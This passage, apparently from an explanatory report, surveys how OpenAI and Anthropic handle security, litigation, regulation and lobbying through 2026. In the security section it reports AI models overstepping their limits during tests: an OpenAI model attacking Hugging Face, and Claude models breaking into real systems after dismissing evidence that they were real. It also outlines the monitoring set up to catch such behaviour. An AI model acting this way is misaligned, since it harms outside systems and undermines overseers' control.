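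Anthropic publishes goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap instead of fixed requirements. As of October 2026, it aimed to make a "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal security list by 1 July 2027. The roadmap also says that Anthropic's models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the models will reach that point several months before the company makes those improvements.

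Anthropic has also been testing how much work researchers could get done on isolated networks. In May 2026 it postponed part of this project to free people and resources for more ordinary security improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had done less on the physical security such networks would need, but planned to run some models for customers or staff in isolated environments soon.

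### The estimate that 5–10% of staff would work on security

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic estimated that the Level 3 standard would require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to work on security or related tasks. When it activated the standard, 5.2% of its employees did such work, which Anthropic described as fulfilling a commitment.

That was barely within the range. Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, according to Contrary's profile of the company, so 5.2% would be about 57 people. Anthropic did not say which jobs it counted as "security-adjacent", so the number of full-time security specialists may have been much smaller.

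The current policy, version 3.4, no longer includes the estimate, so the old figure shouldn't be treated as current, and outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a percentage. With about 5,300 employees in September 2026, the company would need between 265 and 530 people to stay within the old range. It may well have them, since a company building its own data centres needs more guards and engineers than one that rents all its computers.

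A fixed percentage was a crude measure, because a company that doubles its sales force does not need twice as many people to protect the same weights. Still, it was one of the few published figures that let anyone compare the company's spending on security with its spending on everything else.

### Models that entered outside systems during tests

The controls described so far are mainly meant to restrict access to the models. In 2026 both companies found that they also had to prevent their models from accessing other people's computers.

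While trying to complete a task during testing, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Maundrill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI paused some work with advanced models that could run code or reach the internet. It then moved this work into sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can access. It also isolated more of its networks and began continuous security testing.

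OpenAI also built a monitoring system much like the ones it uses on customers. Classifiers flag suspicious model behaviour for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The goal is to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which would be fast enough to stop a slow break-in. But a capable model can do a lot of damage in that time, so the sandbox matters more than the monitoring.

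These changes took up a good deal of research time. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, until it could meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later the pause continued, testing was slower than usual, and OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was on hold. OpenAI clearly put security ahead of product development in this case, though only after a model had attacked another company. It has since released Astra.

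Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. The configuration error was a security mistake that a network engineer could have prevented, but fixing the models' behaviour requires alignment work.

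Anthropic was already planning closer monitoring of its internal systems when it disclosed the first of these cases. By 1 January 2027 it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and models. In October it added goals for the physical security of its data centres and the security of the machines it runs directly. It said it added these goals because its own data centres were growing, so they may not have been a response to the incidents.

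### Restrictions on cryptography findings

By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had to keep secret the weaknesses their models had helped find in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

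Such findings are harder to guard than training methods, because a mathematical idea may fit on a single page and can be used without a data centre. Another research group may also discover it independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. Restricting access can give engineers time to replace a weak system, but only if the companies tell the people who maintain it.

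## Legal and compliance departments

OpenAI and Anthropic employ lawyers to negotiate contracts, answer privacy regulators, defend lawsuits, interpret new AI laws and prepare share sales. Their compliance staff turn legal duties into procedures and keep records to prove that the companies followed them.

### Contracts, privacy and share sales

Business customers want to know who owns the text a model writes for them, and who pays if it infringes somebody's copyright. Anthropic lets its customers own the output. Since around the start of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. The promise helps sales, but it can mean that the legal department has to defend customers in lawsuits as well as the company itself.

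Suppliers also need contracts, and Anthropic requires vendors that hold its data to undergo independent security audits. Its compliance team has obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. It restored the service after adding an age check and giving people a way to object to the use of their data for training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI contested the fine.

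Investors can sue over a misleading S-1, so lawyers preparing a share sale have to check the filing's claims about safety as carefully as its claims about revenue.

### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, but he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books from the online libraries LibGen and PiLiMi.

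Anthropic had won the argument that mattered most to its business, but it still faced potentially enormous damages. A court can award up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, and the case covered 482,460 works, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about 2% of that maximum.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works. The judge cut the lawyers' fees from a requested $187.5 million to about $102 million, which left roughly $3,127 for each claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force generally split this amount equally with their publishers.

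Anthropic was to pay the copyright settlement in four instalments, two of $300 million and two of $450 million, with the last due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki. Its share listing moved the last payment up to within 30 days of the listing, around 20 December 2026, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). Authors were expected to receive their first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

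The lawsuit made piracy very expensive. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to retrain or withdraw Claude. Anthropic had already started buying printed books and scanning them before the authors sued, and in February 2024 it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to run the effort. Alsup ruled that this scanning was lawful.

Anthropic still faces copyright disputes after the settlement. Authors gave up only claims over past copying and training, and can still sue over Claude's output or anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits. Law firms that the judge left out of the fee award have filed two appeals, and one rightsholder has appealed over the settlement's terms.

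### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for training models on its articles. Judge Sidney Stein in New York now oversees 16 related copyright suits, according to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents plaintiffs against OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. At $750 a work, the usual minimum award, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion if it lost on every work, though many may not qualify for an award.

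On 4 September 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule without a trial. The Times argues that OpenAI copied its journalism to build a commercial substitute for it. OpenAI argues that its models learn facts and patterns of language, which nobody owns. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies partly on Alsup's ruling, and that the Times replies that the authors in that case never showed that Claude's output competed with their books. The US Justice Department has filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Stein had not ruled by early November, and any trial would probably be in 2027.

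Much of the factual dispute concerns how often ChatGPT repeats articles word for word. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reported that the company's expert found only 24 cases in 20 million conversations. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in real conversations. But OpenAI has trained its models to refuse requests to repeat articles, and at some point it added a filter that blocks protected text. The publishers therefore wanted older conversations too, and in March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million answers from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

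The case has also changed how OpenAI keeps records. It normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that a court ordered the company in 2025 to keep deleted chats as possible evidence. The order exempted some business customers and ended on 26 September. In October 2025 OpenAI was still storing some chats from April to September, which may include ones that users had deleted. Only a "small, audited" legal and security team could open them.

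OpenAI also had to remove personal details from the 20 million conversations before handing them over. The Times had asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Anthropic agreed to hand over five million conversations in another case.

The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI's correspondence with its lawyers, including its legal department, about deleting pirated data, because it might show that the company knew it was breaking the law. Judge Stein said in January 2026 that the messages might be privileged, but that OpenAI's changing position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

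OpenAI has licensing or partnership deals with more than 20 publications. It signed some of them before the Times sued, so the lawsuit can't be the only reason for the deals.

### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their law firm, Edelson, calls it the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The parents allege that ChatGPT made Adam dependent on it, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

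Other families also sued. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions. The son's estate sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case, according to Daily Journal (2026).

In January 2026, a California judge combined 13 cases against OpenAI into a coordinated proceeding (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). Coordination lets the parties share evidence and argue common legal questions once. The proceeding was still at an early stage in August, when another judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expected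 them to join the proceeding.

In a separate group of cases over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, victims' families filed seven federal suits in April 2026, and people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The families allege that in June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's safety reviewers recommended calling the police and the company's leaders overruled them.

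After the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025, including alerts when a teenager may be in distress (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death*, 2025). In January 2026 it began estimating which users were under 18 (Panzer, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuits hurried these changes, although OpenAI was also under pressure from politicians. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI revised its rules on contacting the police, which gave its reviewers more cases to judge.

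State governments have made similar claims. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting a harmful product as safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their evidence includes OpenAI's promise to devote more of its compute to safety research, which it allegedly broke. If a court agrees that this misled consumers, a company could be liable under consumer law for breaking a promise about its research budget.

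### California's SB 53 and the EU code

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, made some parts of safety frameworks legally binding. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code.

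Neither company publishes a full division of the work, so the last column below is partly an inference from what each department does.

| Task | SB 53 | EU code | Likely departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly and explain changes | Send it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where needed | Researchers set thresholds, and lawyers check the wording |
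| Risk assessment | Publish a summary with each new frontier model | Send the AI Office a detailed report on each model | Frontier safety researchers, with safeguards and security staff |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Security, safeguards or research staff investigate, and lawyers report |
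| Records | Keep unredacted copies of published documents for 5 years | Keep model documentation for 10 years and incident records for 5 | Compliance |
| Staff concerns | Provide an anonymous channel and do not retaliate | Tell staff about the whistleblowing policy and do not retaliate | Legal and human resources |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for either company. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on revenue of roughly $35 billion.

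Lawyers can't do most of this work without researchers. Under SB 53, for example, reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Before the legal deadline, an alignment researcher has to read the model's reasoning, decide whether it was deceptive and judge how much the risk has grown.

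A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows the same overlap. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods. Lawyers can argue about the framework's wording, but tests are needed to establish whether the model can work that way.

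Anthropic keeps its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other rules, and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, the same areas that the EU code singles out. The separation lets Anthropic promise more than the law requires without making every promise enforceable, and weaken the voluntary policy with less legal risk.

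### Size and leadership of the legal teams

Neither company regularly publishes the size of its legal department, and total staff numbers are too broad for a useful estimate. Che Chang was OpenAI's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, in 2025. His predecessor, Jason Kwon, had become chief strategy officer but still spoke for the company about the Times case. Jeff Bleich was Anthropic's general counsel in 2025.

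Both companies also rely on outside law firms, so the size of their legal departments is a poor measure of how much legal work they buy. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 lists four contacts at the company, seven lawyers at Wilson Sonsini and three at Freshfields. Freshfields probably represented the banks selling the shares, because the second firm listed on such a filing usually does.

### What safety staff may publish

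Some former employees complain that company review restricts what safety staff can publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, gave this as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's. Earlier that year, OpenAI abandoned exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Those agreements are better evidence of excessive legal caution than Brundage's complaint, because a ban on criticism goes far beyond protecting technical secrets.

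The recent lawsuits give company lawyers more reason to be cautious. The eight states used OpenAI's disclosures about its model's attack on Hugging Face against the company, and Iowa added a separate claim over testing autonomous agents. The Tumbler Ridge families base much of their case on what OpenAI's safety reviewers allegedly recommended. A lawyer could conclude from these cases that staff should write down fewer warnings, which would make it harder for the company to learn from its mistakes.

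There are good reasons to keep some safety work confidential. A paper on a jailbreak can teach people to use it, a description of an incident can reveal a customer's private conversations, and details of a training method can help a competitor or a foreign government. These risks can justify leaving out details or delaying publication, but they rarely justify hiding that a model behaved dangerously. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it requires, but they must describe and justify what they removed. Developers also must not prevent employees who work on the most serious risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

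Legal caution has not stopped all embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic published its account of Claude's break-ins between July and September 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares, which gave its lawyers good reason under securities rules to watch every public statement. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack while it was defending dozens of lawsuits. But both cases involved other companies' systems, so the news might have come out anyway. A company could more easily withhold a finding that never left its own computers, and outsiders have no way to count the papers that lawyers delayed, cut or stopped.

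## Government affairs and political spending

### From policy research to lobbying

OpenAI's first policy staff worked much like its other researchers. They wrote papers on the malicious use of AI and on competition between developers, and anyone could read and dispute their arguments. Lobbyists, by contrast, do most of their work in private meetings with legislators and officials, often about the wording of a single clause, and the public learns little more than the subject.

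Both companies began lobbying the federal government in 2023, after ChatGPT made legislators curious about AI. Anthropic started in March with outside firms, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1, and OpenAI followed in November. The first bills OpenAI disclosed, listed in ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, were close to its researchers' interests. One dealt with deceptive AI content in elections, and another would have given academics access to computing power. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was reporting talks about copyright, cloud computing, infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy without naming any bills.

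OpenAI tried to influence laws before it registered as a lobbying organisation. In May 2023 Sam Altman urged a Senate committee to set up an agency that would license the most powerful models. A month later Time revealed that OpenAI had privately told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The two positions are compatible, because Altman had in mind future models far more capable than GPT-3, but the private one would have spared a product that OpenAI was already selling.

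The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that OpenAI's global affairs team had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35, and that the company wanted 50 by the end of the year. Anna Makanju, who led the team, told the newspaper that OpenAI was not trying to quash regulation, because its goal was not to maximise profit. Brockman has since told staff to treat revenue as the "north star", which weakens that argument.

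Few of these people were federal lobbyists in the legal sense, which covers only those who spend at least a fifth of their time lobbying for a client. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted three OpenAI lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Most of the 18 probably worked for outside firms, since OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 named only four of its own employees.

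Anthropic registered its own lobbyists in March 2024. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) named seven, three of them new. It was also paying outside firms, including Fierce Government Relations, which assigned six lobbyists to the company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been opening offices in Washington, according to AI Directory's summary of a New York Times story.

### Federal lobbying totals

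Organisations that employ lobbyists must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The table uses the companies' own reports where possible.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.26 million | $0.21–0.28 million |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $0.72 million |
| 2025 | about $2.99 million | $3.13 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.20 million | $1.97 million |

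Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of the quarterly reports on Legilist, a lobbying database. The figures for April to June 2026 come from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). They are consistent with the half-year totals in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report.

The 2023 figures are the least certain. PowerMap (2026) put Anthropic's 2023 spending at $280,000, while Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put it at $210,000. PowerMap also supplied OpenAI's figures for 2023 and 2024. Subtracting them from the three-year total of $5.01 million reported by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, leaves $2.99 million for 2025, which is consistent with the "just under $3 million" in Particle.news'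 *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*.

Some published totals are higher because they add the fees that outside firms report. A company's own report should already include those fees, so adding them risks counting the same money twice. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, when the three companies' own reports came to only $4.42 million. Adding outside firms' fees may explain the difference, so POGO's total can't simply be added to the table.

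OpenAI and Anthropic remain small spenders by the standards of the technology industry. They accounted for about 13% of the $20 million that eleven large companies spent on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Meta spent more than twice as much as both of them combined in the first half of the year. It remained the biggest spender in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

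Anthropic reported spending less than half as much as OpenAI on lobbying in 2024, but about 60% more in the first half of 2026. Part of the increase came from its disputes with the government. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) links the first-quarter spending to the dispute with the Pentagon. In June the Commerce Department put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, which set off a "scramble to negotiate", according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

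### Money for elections

American companies can't give money directly to candidates for Congress, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from employees and passes them on to candidates. Anthropic formed a PAC called AnthroPAC in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It planned to support candidates from both parties. Each employee can give up to $5,000 a year, so if a tenth of Anthropic's staff gave the maximum, the PAC would collect about $2.65 million a year.

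Companies can give much more to independent political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026). The two gifts totalled more than five times what Anthropic had reported for federal lobbying from 2023 to June 2026.

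Leading the Future, a group that favours lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Its founding donors included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to a committee that supports President Trump. The Brockmans' gifts were personal, so they don't count as OpenAI's political spending. Legislators may still take them as a sign of what the company wants, because Greg Brockman helps run it.

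Earle notes that Reed Hastings, the founder of Netflix, sits on Anthropic's board, and that he and his wife have given more than $20 million to Democrats in recent years.

The rival groups opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, part of a $10 million effort by groups with ties to Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to Micah Lasher. One primary can't show whether the money decided the result, but other legislators will have noticed that sponsoring an AI safety law can attract well-funded opposition.

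In a January 2026 California state filing, OpenAI (2026) listed the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition among the political committees it sponsored. That month, OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media agreed to support a joint ballot measure on children's use of AI after proposing rival measures.

### Stated positions and conduct

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Anthropic didn't support the original version and asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and limit lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's changes, and in August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

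OpenAI opposed the bill even after the changes. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that regulating such risks should be left to the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony the year before, but Congress was not close to passing any, so in practice its position meant no binding rules for the time being. Anthropic had obtained a weaker bill than the bill's sponsor wanted, and in return gave it only a lukewarm endorsement.

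Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's next attempt at an AI safety law, three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. This was a clearer commitment, though it required little change, since the company was already publishing a safety framework and accounts of its tests. OpenAI neither endorsed nor formally opposed the bill. It asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or agreed to federal testing.

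OpenAI was less restrained with the bill's supporters. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small non-profit that had campaigned for SB 53, said that OpenAI had sent him a subpoena demanding his private messages about the bill. OpenAI issued the subpoena as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, and Kwon said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. That could justify questions about Encode's donors, but it is a poor reason to ask for messages about a state bill.

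**Federal pre-emption.** Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That spring Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency law instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

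By then Altman had abandoned his earlier request for licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". OpenAI could reasonably have changed its mind about how to regulate AI after two more years of experience, but its new position also suited a company that was releasing products quickly and competing with Chinese developers.

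POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills about AI in the current Congress. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic disclosed lobbying on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which concerns export controls; the KIDS Act, which concerns children's safety online; a proposed commission on the economy of the future; and the annual defence bill. In the second quarter, Anthropic reported work on AI safety standards, and OpenAI reported work on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

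Companies don't have to disclose which side they took on a bill or what wording they asked for. Anthropic's lobbying reports are more specific than OpenAI's, but neither company's reports can show whether its lobbyists strengthened or weakened a proposal. Public letters are better evidence because legislators and journalists can quote them back to the company.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

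In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. The contract barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. He also warned that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

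The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. In late February 2026, after Amodei refused to remove Anthropic's limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

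Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said it included limits on surveillance and the use of force similar to Anthropic's. A few days later, after criticism from employees and users, OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance, and Altman admitted the deal had looked opportunistic. If the two contracts' limits were that similar, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic must have been partly about who gets to interpret them.

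Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions in one case. Anthropic filed the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under a 2018 law on government purchases of information technology. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use.

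Before acting under the law, an agency head must decide in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also notify the supplier and let it respond, though the agency can delay this in urgent cases. It can then refuse to buy from the supplier and bar contractors from using the supplier's products in work for the agency.

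On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Judge Gregory Katsas gave the majority's reasons. Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company and the department had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the department couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed.

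The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had punished it for its opinions. In their view, the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. They found the notice adequate because the department had told Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The Pentagon's worry about reliability was reasonable, since a military can't easily depend on a tool whose supplier may object halfway through an operation, but the department could have dealt with that by ending the contract. The law's main examples are sabotage and malicious tampering, which are quite unlike a restriction that a supplier openly writes into a contract. The ruling also treats Claude's ability to refuse a request, which Anthropic's safety training is partly meant to produce, as evidence that the model is a security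 risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers might gain from its exclusion.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said the government had skipped the notice Congress required and the decision conflicted with the California ruling. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

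Anthropic also lobbied Congress over the dispute. Its first-quarter lobbying report lists defence procurement, supply-chain risk and the Pentagon's acceptable use policy, and the company also lobbied on related parts of the defence bill. Anthropic's lawyers and lobbyists thus spent most of a year dealing with a dispute over a usage rule that the safeguards team had written.

### Political backlash as a business risk

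Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its views on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company mentioned possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff.

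Anthropic also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and warned that the Commerce Department might bring back export controls and that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. Lawyers list every plausible risk in a filing like this, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely each one is. But two of the risks in the filing had already occurred. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and the Commerce Department had restricted its models. Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

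### Safety mission or business interest

Anthropic's defenders can argue that its lobbying is a form of safety work. One company's caution does little if its competitors ignore the danger, and only a government can make all of them follow a rule. On this view, spending $40 million on candidates who support regulation could reduce risk more than spending it on Anthropic's own research. The company's dispute with the Pentagon supports this view, because accepting the government's terms would have been much easier.

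Critics see Anthropic as an established company trying to keep competitors out. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post that a company gains from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". The charge fits export controls better than SB 53, whose main duties don't apply to most start-ups. Anthropic argues that keeping advanced chips from China protects American security, but the same controls hold back DeepSeek and other companies that sell cheaper models.

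OpenAI can make a safety argument for pre-empting state laws, because a strong national standard would cover developers in every state. That argument would be more convincing if the company had asked for the standard to be in place before the state laws were pre-empted. Its lobbying on copyright and cloud computing is largely about the cost of training and selling models and has little to do with preventing severe harm.

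Anthropic also lobbies for commercial reasons. Its federal lobbying reports cover energy permits, health care and government purchasing alongside AI safety. After the quarrel with Sacks, Amodei published a statement that stressed the company's cooperation with the Trump administration. The reports give only one spending total per quarter, so readers can't tell how much went to arguing for safety standards and how much to seeking power for Anthropic's data centres.

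## Who was hired, and from where

OpenAI and Anthropic staffed many of these departments with people who had done similar work at older technology companies. The table lists 18 people who founded or led a department, or who lead its investigations. "Promoted" means the company gave the job to someone who already worked there.

| Company and function | Person | In the job | Came from | Next post |
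|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, trust and safety | Dave Willner | about early 2022 to July 2023 | Airbnb, earlier Facebook | Adviser to Anthropic, co-founder of Zentropi |
| OpenAI, safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | until 2026 | Promoted (joined 2021) | – |
| OpenAI, security | Matt Knight | first security hire, 2020; security chief from September 2024 | Promoted | OpenAI security products; left January 2026 |
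| OpenAI, security | Dane Stuckey | from October 2024 | Palantir | – |
| OpenAI, investigations | Ben Nimmo | from February 2024 | Meta, earlier Graphika | – |
| OpenAI, legal | Jason Kwon | until July 2023 | Y Combinator Continuity | OpenAI chief strategy officer |
| OpenAI, legal | Che Chang | from July 2023 | Promoted (joined 2021 from Amazon) | – |
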